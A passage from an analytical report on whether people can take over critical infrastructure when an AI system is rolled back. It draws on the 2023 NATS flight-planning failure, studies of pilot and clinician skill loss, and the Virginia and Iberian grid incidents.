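| Thirteen | 312 | None | No limit |
| Twelve | 288 | 12 | 15 days |
| Ten | 240 | 60 | 3 days |
| Eight | 192 | 108 | 40 hours |
| Six | 144 | 156 | 28 hours |

Losing four of ten controllers reduces manual capacity by 40% but reduces the time available by about 60%. A manager who looks only at headcount will therefore underestimate how quickly problems develop.

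The operator has three remedies. The first is to add staff. The operator can't train a new controller in 28 hours, but it could keep a list of recently retired controllers or share staff with a neighbouring control room, as long as they hold current qualifications and practise on this grid. A room with six qualified controllers would need seven more to keep up with 300 requests a day.

Reducing demand works faster. Crews could postpone routine maintenance to bring the number of requests down to what the controllers can check. They would have to postpone 60 requests a day, or one in five, with ten controllers, and more than half with six. After four weeks with ten controllers, though, 1,680 postponed jobs would be waiting, and some of the neglected equipment might have failed and produced urgent requests.

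The operator can also rank requests by urgency. Suppose 100 of the 300 daily requests involve customers without power or danger to people. Six controllers could check all 100 and 44 of the others. The queue would still grow by 156 a day, but it would contain only routine requests. Ranking therefore gives the controllers more time only if more than 180 routine requests can safely wait.

Sorting the requests also takes controllers' time. If a controller spends two minutes on each, 300 requests take ten hours, and six controllers can do only 114 checks a day instead of 144. Crews could label their own requests under a written rule instead, but every crew would have a reason to call its job urgent.

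### The British air traffic failure of August 2023

NATS had to use versions of the last two remedies on Monday 28 August 2023, when its software for processing flight plans stopped on one of the busiest days of the year. The software did not use AI. The main account is the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel that the UK's Civil Aviation Authority set up.

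Airlines must file a plan for each flight through controlled airspace. The software had to find the part of the route that crossed the UK and pass it to air traffic controllers. At 08:32, it received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace, then searched for the point where it would leave. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan. The next was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. That code did appear in the original plan, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

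The software calculated that the aircraft would leave the UK well before it arrived. The main system treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself to avoid sending corrupt data to controllers. The backup system took over, received the same flight plan and stopped for the same reason. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

The main and backup systems both stopped as their designers intended, and the Civil Aviation Authority review found no reports of safety incidents resulting directly from the failure. But the backup ran the same software on the same type of hardware, so it could protect against a hardware failure but not a software fault. A second copy of an AI model would have the same weakness.

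In June 2024, NATS discovered that the 2018 version of the software would have passed the troublesome plan to a person and continued processing the rest. The supplier had left out the necessary check when it rewrote the software in 2021. Nobody knew this on the day, so going back to the 2018 version was not a practical option.

With both systems down, people had to type in the data. The software handled 700 to 800 flight plans in a typical busy hour and about 900 at peak, while people could enter about 60 an hour. The control centre at Swanwick in southern England had seven terminals for this. The centre at Prestwick in Scotland also had terminals, but nobody had trained its staff to enter complete plans.

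The system held another four hours of flight plans, which gave NATS some time. But aircraft change their speed, height and route, so the stored information became less accurate from the moment the software stopped. Staff prioritized updating the information on flights already in the air, because controllers rely on it to keep aircraft apart. NATS then limited flights to the number staff could keep up with.

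| Time | What happened | Flights allowed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems stop, and staff begin entering data by hand | No special limit |
| 11:00 | The first limit takes effect | 360 |
| 12:30 | NATS tightens the limit, and the stored plans run out two minutes later | 60 |
| 13:00 | NATS tightens the limit again | 30 |
| 14:27 | The software starts processing plans again | 30 |
| 15:24 | NATS begins to ease the limits | Rising |
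| 18:03 | The last limit ends | No special limit |

The limits applied only to flights from airports in and around Europe. Long-distance flights could still set off from elsewhere, and NATS could not reduce the number already on their way. An operator that plans to cope by cutting demand should therefore check how much of it they control.

The software was out of action for about six hours, but the disruption continued for days because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. The Civil Aviation Authority estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, about 95,000 had delays of over three hours, and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. NATS says roughly 75% of the day's planned flights still operated.

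### What held up the recovery

Several of the seven requirements were missing, among the engineers as well as the people typing in data. The engineers on site did not have permission to do a full restart. A more specialised engineer did, but he was on call at home because it was a public holiday. He arrived at 11:47, more than three hours after the failure, and the restart did not work.

The engineers also did not clearly understand the data. The plan that caused the failure was still at the front of a queue, so each time they reconnected the system, it received the plan again and stopped. The supplier's engineers understood how the two systems worked together and estimated that they found a solution within 30 minutes, but NATS did not contact them until more than four hours after the failure. The panel also criticised NATS for having no clear documentation of how the systems connected and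 no single manager in charge of the incident.

The panel made 34 recommendations. It asked NATS to review its fallback arrangements so it could avoid flight limits for as long as possible, to have suitably skilled engineers on site at busy times, and to explain which of its backups use different software. It also wanted airlines, airports and NATS to rehearse major failures together regularly.

The panel also recommended that the Civil Aviation Authority give more weight to how much traffic the fallback could handle when choosing which new systems to audit. The regulator had looked mainly at safety and did not normally consider capacity. A regulator of AI could easily make the same mistake, because a fallback that safely serves less than a tenth of normal demand would pass a test of safety alone.

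Progress on the fallback was slow. The first joint rehearsal took place in February 2025, and the industry planned to repeat it every year, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL’s August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025). (NERL is the part of NATS that ran the system.) In December 2025, the regulator still wanted more evidence before it would close the recommendation on fallback arrangements. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Addendum* (2026) reports that NATS has since supplied that evidence and that all 34 recommendations are complete or part of continuing practice. It does not give the number of flight plans people could now process in an hour.

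The case is strong evidence that manual capacity can be far smaller than people assume, even in a well-run organisation with a good safety record. It is weaker evidence about how an AI rollback would go. Typing in a flight plan takes less judgement than approving a switch, and the software stopped without warning. After a rollback, the AI might still be able to advise people, which could help them work faster. But NATS only had to repair a known product and had it working the same day, whereas an operator that has lost confidence in its AI may need people to run the system manually for weeks.

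### Real and merely documented fallback

One test proposed in discussions of AI safety is whether an institution could run for 72 hours without its AI, under stress and starting this week. The operator therefore can't count on staff it has yet to hire or assume a quiet day. The proposal distinguishes real fallback from fallback that exists only in documents. Real fallback has definite triggers, staff who know which of them can switch the AI off, and a procedure they have practised. Managers have also watched the team keep the service within its limits.

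The control room with ten controllers would pass only if the queue started empty and nothing unusual happened. The queue would then reach the limit of 180 requests after exactly 72 hours. If 30 requests were already waiting, it would reach the limit after 60 hours, and a storm would make the room fail much sooner. NATS would have failed too. It told the panel that its staff could manage for only about two hours before it had to limit flights.

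Seventy-two hours is a useful minimum for a test of running without the AI because it is long enough to require shift changes, rest and a second team. But an operator that passes may still have a full queue after three days, and the AI may not be ready to go back into service. If repairing and testing the AI would take longer than 72 hours, the operator should plan to run without it for that long.

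Government guidance covers many of the same preparations in less measurable terms. The U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with other American agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. It covers AI in the computer systems that control physical equipment in places such as power stations and waterworks.

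CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It recommends written procedures for normal work and for incidents, and training that maintains staff skills while the AI is in use. Staff should be able to check the AI's output independently, for instance by reading a separate temperature sensor. Operators should also secure the right to disable AI features in the products they buy, which would have helped the control room when its supplier replaced the old display.

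The guidance comes close to automatic rollback in places. It recommends setting thresholds for when to return to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's output no longer meets performance or safety standards. Operators should have a way to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and their emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. CISA also advises them to maintain a "known good state", or limits for safe behaviour, so that they know when to repair a system or restore it from a backup.

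A known good state in this sense describes equipment and software. An operator can copy and store those, but not a team of ten qualified controllers. The guidance, which is voluntary, does not tell operators to measure how much work their staff could handle, state how long they could keep that up, or set an expiry date on the result. An operator could follow it carefully and still find, as NATS did, that its manual procedure works but is more than ten times too slow.

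Conventional automation can greatly reduce the work left for people. If simple software could apply fixed rules to the 100 most routine requests in the control room, ten controllers could handle the other 200. The operator would have to test that software as part of the fallback and make sure it did not share data or components with the AI that could make both fail together.

In December 2015, attackers took remote control of equipment at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. The companies restored it within hours by sending staff to the substations to close the circuit breakers by hand. This required breakers that people could operate on site, and staff who could reach them and knew how to use them.

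The attack helped persuade the U.S. Congress to pass the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, which became law in December 2019 as part of the annual defence bill. The act set up a two-year pilot programme in which national laboratories and volunteer energy companies would look for weaknesses in industrial control systems and evaluate ways to isolate the most critical systems, including by using non-digital controls and devices that people operate physically. The programme was about cyberattacks, but manual controls are also useful when an AI is unreliable. They help only with the physical part of the work, though, because a person turning a switch by hand still needs another way to find out whether a repair crew is touching the line.

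### What it costs to keep people ready

Keeping people ready to take over means paying them to wait for something that may never happen, an objection the panel in the British case largely accepted. NATS estimated that it would need about 200 more staff, on call around the clock during the seven busiest months, to process 80% as many flight plans by hand as the software did. This would cost £10.75 million a year. The company also said that so much typing would produce more errors and create an unacceptable safety risk.

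These figures can be compared with the cost of the failure, which the panel put at roughly £75 million to £100 million, including about £65 million for the airlines. Let K be the yearly cost of manual capacity, f the expected number of takeovers a year and S the loss that the extra capacity would avoid each time. On cost alone, the capacity is worth having if

K < f × S

Assuming 200 more staff would have prevented the whole loss, employing them would have been worth the money if such failures happened more often than about once every seven to nine years. The software failed after nearly five years in service. The panel could still be right, because one failure is weak evidence of how often to expect another, and 80% of normal capacity would not have prevented every cancellation. The safety objection would also remain even if the money were available. But the cost was not high enough for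 an operator to dismiss the idea without doing the calculation.

The comparison may be more favourable for an AI system with an automatic trigger, because people would have to take over more often. A trigger set at six errors a week would take control away from even an AI that is working properly about once every 62 weeks. An operator that adopts such a trigger can't treat a takeover as a remote possibility when deciding how many people to employ.

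The losses from a failure may also fall on someone other than the company that decides how much manual capacity to keep. NATS would have had to employ the extra staff, while airlines and passengers bore much of the cost of the failure. An operator that weighs the cost of manual capacity only against its own losses will therefore provide too little of it. The panel recommended that the regulator review NATS's financial incentives to strengthen the reward for a reliable service as well as a safe one.

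Keeping people on standby costs less if it is limited to the periods when a failure would do the most damage. NATS estimated that having specialised engineers on site at all times would require 102 more staff and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. The panel did not think this was necessarily justified, but it saw a case for doing so in the busier summer months. The control room could similarly have more controllers available during the storm season.

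It could also give the extra controllers useful work. The weekly audit alone would fill more than eight shifts, and planning maintenance would fill others. This would be better for their skills and the budget. NATS warned that engineers employed only as cover might struggle to keep their expertise, because its specialists maintain theirs by working on projects.

These cost figures are all one company's estimates for one service. They are not enough to estimate the cost of manual capacity at a hospital or a bank, where the work takes different skills and customers may be more or less able to wait. An operator can make its own estimate during a fallback test by recording how many people it used and how much work they completed.

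If full manual capacity is too expensive, the operator can plan for a smaller service that people can run. In the control room, this might mean ten controllers and a standing agreement that crews will send no more than 240 requests a day during a rollback. The operator would need to decide in advance which jobs could wait, and test the agreement with both the controllers and the crews. If the crews could not safely postpone the excess work for as long as the AI might be unavailable, the smaller service would not be a human-runnable state.

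## How fast do people lose the ability to take over?

An operator that has tested its human-runnable state needs to know how long the result will stay valid. It can recount the staff and recheck the equipment at any time, but people's abilities are harder to track. A controller may become slow or careless at checking requests after six months without doing it. Even one who checked requests yesterday may be unable to take over at 10:00 this morning, because they don't know which lines are out of service or where the crews are working.

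People lose skill over months, and practice can prevent or repair the loss. Even the most skilled controller may not know the current situation and has to rebuild that knowledge at every handover.

### Hand skills and thinking skills

Pilots, who have relied on automation for decades, lose some skills faster than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which pilots trained until they were proficient, went four months without flying and were then tested again. They could still read the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

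Airline pilots fly constantly, but automation does much of the flying. Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience. Only two ever practised flying with both the autopilot and the flight director off. The flight director is a display that shows the pilot which way to steer. None practised navigating with the older radio equipment, which requires the pilot to follow the route step by step.

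The pilots flew reasonably well by hand despite the lack of practice. During arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed 15% of the time, compared with 8% on autopilot, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They had more trouble when they also had to navigate for themselves.

| Navigation error without the flight computer | Pilots who made it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
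| Did not set the correct course for the final approach | 4 |
| Misjudged the point for abandoning the landing | 7 |
| Descended below the minimum permitted altitude | 3 |
| Flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing | 6 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant navigation error. Nearly all of them still knew how to tune the radio equipment, but they went wrong when they stopped checking where they were and what had to happen next. Four pilots read a lower altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it.

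The experiment has no earlier scores for the same pilots, so it can't show how much skill each had lost or how quickly. But the contrast between the two kinds of skill fits the 1971 result, and it is worrying for the control room. Pressing the button to approve a request takes almost no manual skill. The difficult part is working out how the switch will affect the rest of the grid, which is closer to the navigation that the pilots found hard.

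### Colonoscopy before and after AI

A Polish colonoscopy study has the earlier scores that the pilot study lacked. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres then switched it on or off depending on the date, so the doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it.

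The researchers, writing in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared colonoscopies done without AI, 795 from the three months before the AI arrived and 648 from the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

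This was an observational comparison, so something other than the AI may have changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from the waiting list, who may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

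On days when the AI was on, the doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had any AI. This is hard to explain by lost skill alone. Perhaps their skills had declined and the software made up only part of the loss, but a change in the patients would produce the same pattern.

If the AI did cause the fall, it probably wasn't because doctors forgot their skills. Nearly half of the colonoscopies after the AI was introduced were done without it, so these doctors were getting plenty of practice. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such help become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. If so, giving people regular manual work may not be enough to preserve their skills.

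A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that does not need a laboratory test.

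| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI than before it, but the trial is too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning the job, and on average more than a year passed between their first and last periods, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some harm from the AI.

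Pedersen and colleagues point out that the doctors in the Polish study were still using AI on other days, while those in the Norwegian study had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore disappear once people have worked without AI for a while. If so, controllers would be likely to make their worst decisions in the first days of a rollback, when the backlog is growing and they are under the most pressure.

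Neither study closely matches how the control room uses its AI. A doctor using the software still steers the instrument and looks at the whole bowel. Controllers whose AI acts without review may not check a single request for months, so they could lose more skill than either group of doctors.

### People who learn the job with AI

Casner and colleagues warn that their findings apply to pilots who had mastered hand-flying before relying on automation. A control room will have staff with comparable experience only until the controllers who learned the job without AI retire, and their replacements may never learn to do it unaided.

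Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using a programming tool that was new to them. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant capable of writing the entire solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored about 4 points lower, and had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

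The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work. The programmers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI group, and had to work out how to fix them. Shen and Tamkin think this is probably how they learned more.

The way people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four participants who had it write the code averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts, and fixed their own mistakes, averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and because participants chose their own approach, the second group may just have been keener to learn.

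*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) helps distinguish learning less from forgetting faster. Students with AI scored 89% on a coding task, against 69% for those without. On a quiz straight afterwards, the AI users scored 41% against 53%, and two days later 39% against 52%. The gap barely changed, so the AI users had learned less to begin with but forgot no faster than the others. A manager who saw only the coding scores would have thought the AI users were the stronger group.

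Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. Once the AI was no longer available, people who had used it did worse and were more likely to give up than those who had not.

Other trials found no loss. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) gave people a follow-up exercise without AI immediately after a task. Earlier access to AI did no detectable harm, and some of the benefit carried over. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a coding study in which AI users did far better during practice and then scored 61.3% without AI, almost the same as the comparison group's 62.9%.

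Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews trials that found both gains and losses in people's unaided performance after using AI. In one, access to AI raised people's later unaided scores, and most of the gain remained a week later. In another, with about a thousand high-school students, an ordinary chatbot lowered later math exam scores by 17%, while a version that gave hints instead of answers caused no detectable loss. Fan concludes that the results seem to depend on how much of the thinking people still do themselves, but that no trial has established this directly. She also argues that nobody can yet tell whether AI is eroding skills across populations, because the trials are small and the large datasets on AI use don't measure what people can do without it.

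Most of these experiments lasted from an hour to a few weeks, and many of the participants were students, so the results can't show how competent a new controller will be after two years. They still give control rooms a reason to train new staff on real requests before they see the AI's answers, and to have the AI explain and give hints during training rather than decide for them.

### Knowing what is happening at the handover

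Casner and colleagues also tested what pilots did when their instruments gave false readings. In the hardest case, the researchers blocked the system that measures air pressure, so every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong. They had also secretly disabled the warnings that normally alert pilots to a failed instrument.

All 16 pilots said that something was wrong, and 15 eventually diagnosed the problem. But 15 had already followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, which means the aircraft was almost too slow for its wings to hold it up. In response, 14 pilots lowered the nose, as they should, but only five increased the engine power. Half of the pilots solved the problem after no more than two warnings, while the other half had between four and 13.

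Noticing a problem was therefore much easier than understanding it in time. This matters for a rollback because controllers learn from the trigger only that the AI has breached its threshold. They still have to work out which of last night's approvals were wrong and what state the grid is in now.

People's attention also drifts when they supervise automation. About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with about 7% when they flew entirely by hand. The pilots whose minds wandered most also made more navigation errors and took longer to sort out the false airspeed. With only 16 pilots, the study can't show that mind-wandering caused the errors, but it suggests that a person sitting in front of the screen may not be ready to take over.

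A simple calculation shows why a handover takes longer when the situation is complicated. Suppose a controller needs r minutes to understand each line that is out of service, k lines are out at the start, and c further changes happen every minute while the controller is reading. The time needed to catch up, T, has to cover the original lines and everything that changes in the meantime:

T = r(k + cT), which gives T = rk/(1 − cr)

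In a hypothetical example, a controller needs two minutes to understand each line that is out and each new change. On an ordinary day, with ten lines out and six changes an hour, the controller catches up in 25 minutes. After a storm, with 30 lines out and 24 changes an hour, catching up takes five hours. Only three times as many lines are out, but the situation changes almost as fast as the controller can read about it. At 30 changes an hour, the controller would never catch up.

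At the storm's rate of 900 requests a day, the queue would reach its limit after 4.8 hours, before the controller understood the grid well enough to approve any requests. The two-hour handover in the control room's tests would not predict how long a handover would take in the storm.

Several controllers could divide the reading, but somebody still has to combine what they read, because two repairs that are safe on their own may cut off a hospital if they happen at the same time. Ten lines make 45 possible pairs, and 30 lines make 435. Good software can rule out most of these pairs, but only if it works without the AI.

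A controller who had followed the grid throughout the storm and had only five lines left to read about would catch up in 50 minutes instead of five hours. One person on each shift could be assigned to follow the grid this way while the AI is still in charge. To stay attentive, they could write down what they expect the AI to do next, or decide a few requests themselves before seeing its answer.

Casner and colleagues counted errors but did not time a handover, so an operator can't take a handover time from their work. Handover times from cars would not be much use either, since a driver controls only one vehicle and can see the road. The control room has to measure its own handovers. It should record both when a controller makes the first decision and when the controllers' speed and error rate return to normal, which could be hours later. If the operator records only the first time, it will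 think people have finished taking over when they have only started.

### How often to practise

None of these studies compared different intervals between drills, so there is little evidence for any particular schedule. The 1971 experiment found a clear loss of thinking skills after four months without flying, but it did not show when the loss began. Casner and colleagues recommend practicing these skills more often but don't say how often. Under American rules, a pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years may still fly by sight without passengers, but the limit for flying on instruments is six months. These limits reflect the difference between the two kinds of skill, though a pilot who meets the six-month rule may still be out of practice.

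The control room has little spare capacity to make up for controllers who are out of practice. If lack of practice raised the time for each check from 20 minutes to 22, even thirteen controllers would fall behind by about 16 requests a day, and the queue would reach its limit in 11 days.

Lost accuracy could do more damage than lost speed, and it would not show up as a backlog. Suppose ten requests a day are unsafe, and practised controllers catch nine of them. If they became a fifth less likely to catch each one, they would miss nearly three a day instead of one.

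A cautious operator might begin with one manual shift a month for each controller. Thirteen controllers would together check 312 requests a month, about 3% of the total, while the AI ran in shadow mode. If their results held up, the operator could try longer gaps, basing the interval on its own evidence, which nobody else can supply.

Rotating people through manual work also keeps them familiar with the current grid, which a training exercise based on last year's map would not. But the Polish result suggests that rotation alone may not be enough. Those doctors worked without AI nearly half the time, and their detection rate still fell, whatever the reason.

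Casner and colleagues think computer-based simulators may be an effective way to maintain thinking skills, and a simulator can stage a dangerous request without putting a crew at risk. The content of the exercises matters, though. Seven of the 16 pilots said their airline's training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, yet they handled the failures no better than the rest. The researchers suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. Controllers who rehearse the same storm every spring could similarly get better at handling that storm but not others.

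A simulator can't replace the full fallback test, because it doesn't show how long controllers would need to understand the real grid on a bad day.

### Measuring people with the AI off

The operator can tell whether practice is working only by testing people without the AI, which can be hard to arrange. In Shen and Tamkin's early trials, about a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. The researchers solved this by switching recruitment platforms and checking screen recordings. In the control room, the operator should cut the controllers' access to the AI during a test instead of asking them not to use it.

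Tests of this kind may also encourage people to use AI in ways that preserve their skills. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of heavy reliance on AI during practice were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of two major contests. This may be because contests that ban AI select people who use it to learn rather than to avoid learning. The study is observational, so the contestants may instead have been more talented or determined.

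A test needs enough cases to detect a real decline. Suppose auditors slip ten unsafe requests into each controller's exercise. A controller who used to catch 90% of them and now catches 72% would still catch at least eight about 44% of the time, so the decline could go unnoticed. Budzyń and colleagues had the same difficulty and warned against reading much into the results of individual doctors. If all thirteen controllers declined this much, they would be expected to catch about 94 of 130 unsafe requests instead of 117, which is much harder to miss. The operator should therefore use the combined result to decide how often to practise, and test individuals repeatedly before judging them.

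Adding up individual results still doesn't show how well a team will work together. These studies measured almost only individual performance. Casner and colleagues told the second pilot in the simulator not to point out problems or suggest solutions, which a colleague would do on a real flight. A team might do better than its members. If two controllers each miss 28% of unsafe requests, and their mistakes are unrelated, only about 8% of unsafe requests will get past both.

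But colleagues who have relied on the same AI for the same two years may well have forgotten the same things. If so, a second check will catch far fewer mistakes. An organisation can also lose its ability to take over while its remaining controllers are all as skilled as ever, because the only person who knew how to restart the old display has left. Only an exercise with the whole team on the real equipment would reveal that.

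## What can rollback break in critical infrastructure?

A rollback can do harm even when the people taking over are rested, well practised and numerous enough. Some services cannot stop while people take over. An electricity grid has to match supply to demand every second, and a driverless car in the middle of an intersection blocks traffic until it moves. Withdrawing control from such services is itself hazardous, so an automatic rollback can cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent.

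A rollback can cause failures in at least four ways. Many systems may react at the same moment. Equipment that protects one part of a system may endanger the rest. Requests for human help may arrive faster than people can answer them. The state that people restore may be worse than the one they left. Each of these has happened in a well-documented case, though only one of the four involved AI and none began with an audit. The cases show how such failures develop, but not how often a rollback would cause one.

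### Many systems reacting at once

On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of demand suddenly left the electricity grid in Northern Virginia, which has a high concentration of data centres. The data centres' own equipment had switched them to backup power, without any utility cutting them off. The main account is *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid.

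At about 7 pm, a lightning arrester failed on a transmission line and caused a fault. Automatic switches disconnected the line and then tried several times to reconnect it from each end, in case the fault had cleared. It had not, so the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, and the grid's protection worked properly every time.

A data centre can normally cope with such a short dip. Its batteries take over until the voltage recovers, and the load then returns to the grid. But some of the data centres also had equipment that counts voltage dips and moves the site to backup power if it detects a set number within a set time, typically three in a minute. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, a NERC presentation, calls this "3 strikes you're out". After the switch, the site stays off the grid until someone reconnects it manually.

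The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW left the grid at that point and did not return for hours, although the three dips had lasted only 166 milliseconds in total.

The rule makes sense for a single data centre, because repeated dips suggest an unreliable supply. But many sites had similar rules and detected the same dips. When a grid loses demand, its frequency and voltage rise. This time the frequency rose only slightly and the voltage peaked at 7% above nominal, which operators corrected without serious difficulty. But planners had traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of power stations, not of this much demand.

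A larger loss followed on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, the regional grid operator, a mechanical failure took a line out of service and 2,970 MW of data centre demand disconnected. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 MW. Its operators brought supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes, and the grid again avoided serious harm. The chair of PJM's operating committee said the data centres were disconnecting too early.

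The owners of these sites may not notice that anything has gone wrong. Power Magazine points out that the grid's trouble does not appear as a problem in a data centre's own event log. From the owner's point of view, the protection worked, which helps explain why the problem has lasted. U.S. regulators ordered NERC in July 2026 to write enforceable standards for such sites, but PJM does not expect the rules on how well the sites must tolerate voltage dips until 2027.

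Many AI systems could lose authority at the same time because they share a model, a trigger or a disturbance. This is called a common-cause rollback. For example, a software update might make the audit records unreadable at ten control rooms on the same morning. If each room treats unreadable records as errors, all ten AIs lose their authority even though they are sound.

A common-cause rollback, which affects every control room at once, would undermine any plan that relies on borrowing staff. Suppose ten rooms each have ten controllers and need three more during a rollback, and together they pay for a relief team of six, enough for two rooms. If each room independently has a false rollback about every 62 weeks, lasting four weeks, three or more rooms will need help at once only about 2% of the time, so the relief team looks adequate. In a common-cause rollback, though, the ten rooms need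 30 extra controllers at once. The relief team can cover only two rooms, and the other eight will reach their queue limits within three days.

### When local protection endangers the whole system

At 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The official *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

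Grid operators control voltage partly by managing reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage. Many Spanish renewable plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output. When one of these plants reduced its output or disconnected, it absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose.

Spanish and French operators had spent part of the previous half hour reducing oscillations, which are repeated swings in power and voltage across the grid. Their measures worked but also raised the voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes what followed.

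| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages begin to rise, and large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
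| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects, and the system collapses |

A power plant disconnects at high voltage to protect its equipment. But each disconnection pushed the voltage higher for the remaining plants, some of which then disconnected too.

Some of this protection acted sooner than it should have. Some plants were set to disconnect at a lower voltage than the rules required, and others disconnected instantly instead of allowing time for a spike to pass. Enlit World reports that some equipment measured the voltage away from the plant's grid connection point. Even correct settings left little or no margin, because Spain allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440.

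The grid's emergency defences also worked as designed but failed to stop the collapse. They automatically disconnect customers when frequency falls, a sign of too little generation. The main threat here was high voltage, and losing demand tends to raise voltage further, as it did in Virginia.

Operators could not have acted fast enough either. Spain had shunt reactors, which lower voltage by absorbing reactive power, but operators had to switch them on manually. Only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, partly because operators had disconnected some of them when voltage was low during the oscillations. The panel recommended controlling them automatically. Some functions in critical infrastructure require action within seconds, so they have no human-runnable state. If an AI performs such a function, its fallback has to be simpler automation.

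#### What is still in dispute

The panel found no single cause, and its report does not assign legal responsibility. In April 2026, Spain's energy regulator opened proceedings over suspected rule breaches. Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026) reports that the proceedings involve Red Eléctrica, the national grid operator, and installations owned by several large energy companies. CNMC (2026), a notice from the regulator, stresses that opening a case does not attribute the blackout to the company concerned. The cases can take nine to eighteen months.

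According to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*, the panel could not establish why most of the early plant disconnections happened, so it is impossible to say how many were necessary to protect equipment and how many resulted from poor settings.

UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), written by British energy researchers, rejects some commentators' claims that renewable energy or a lack of inertia caused the blackout. Inertia is the resistance to changes in frequency that comes from heavy spinning generators. The panel's simulations showed that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step with Europe even with much more of it. Renewable plants could have helped to control the voltage, but Spanish rules did not require them to. Some conventional power stations also provided less voltage control than they should have.

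#### How a rollback could spread

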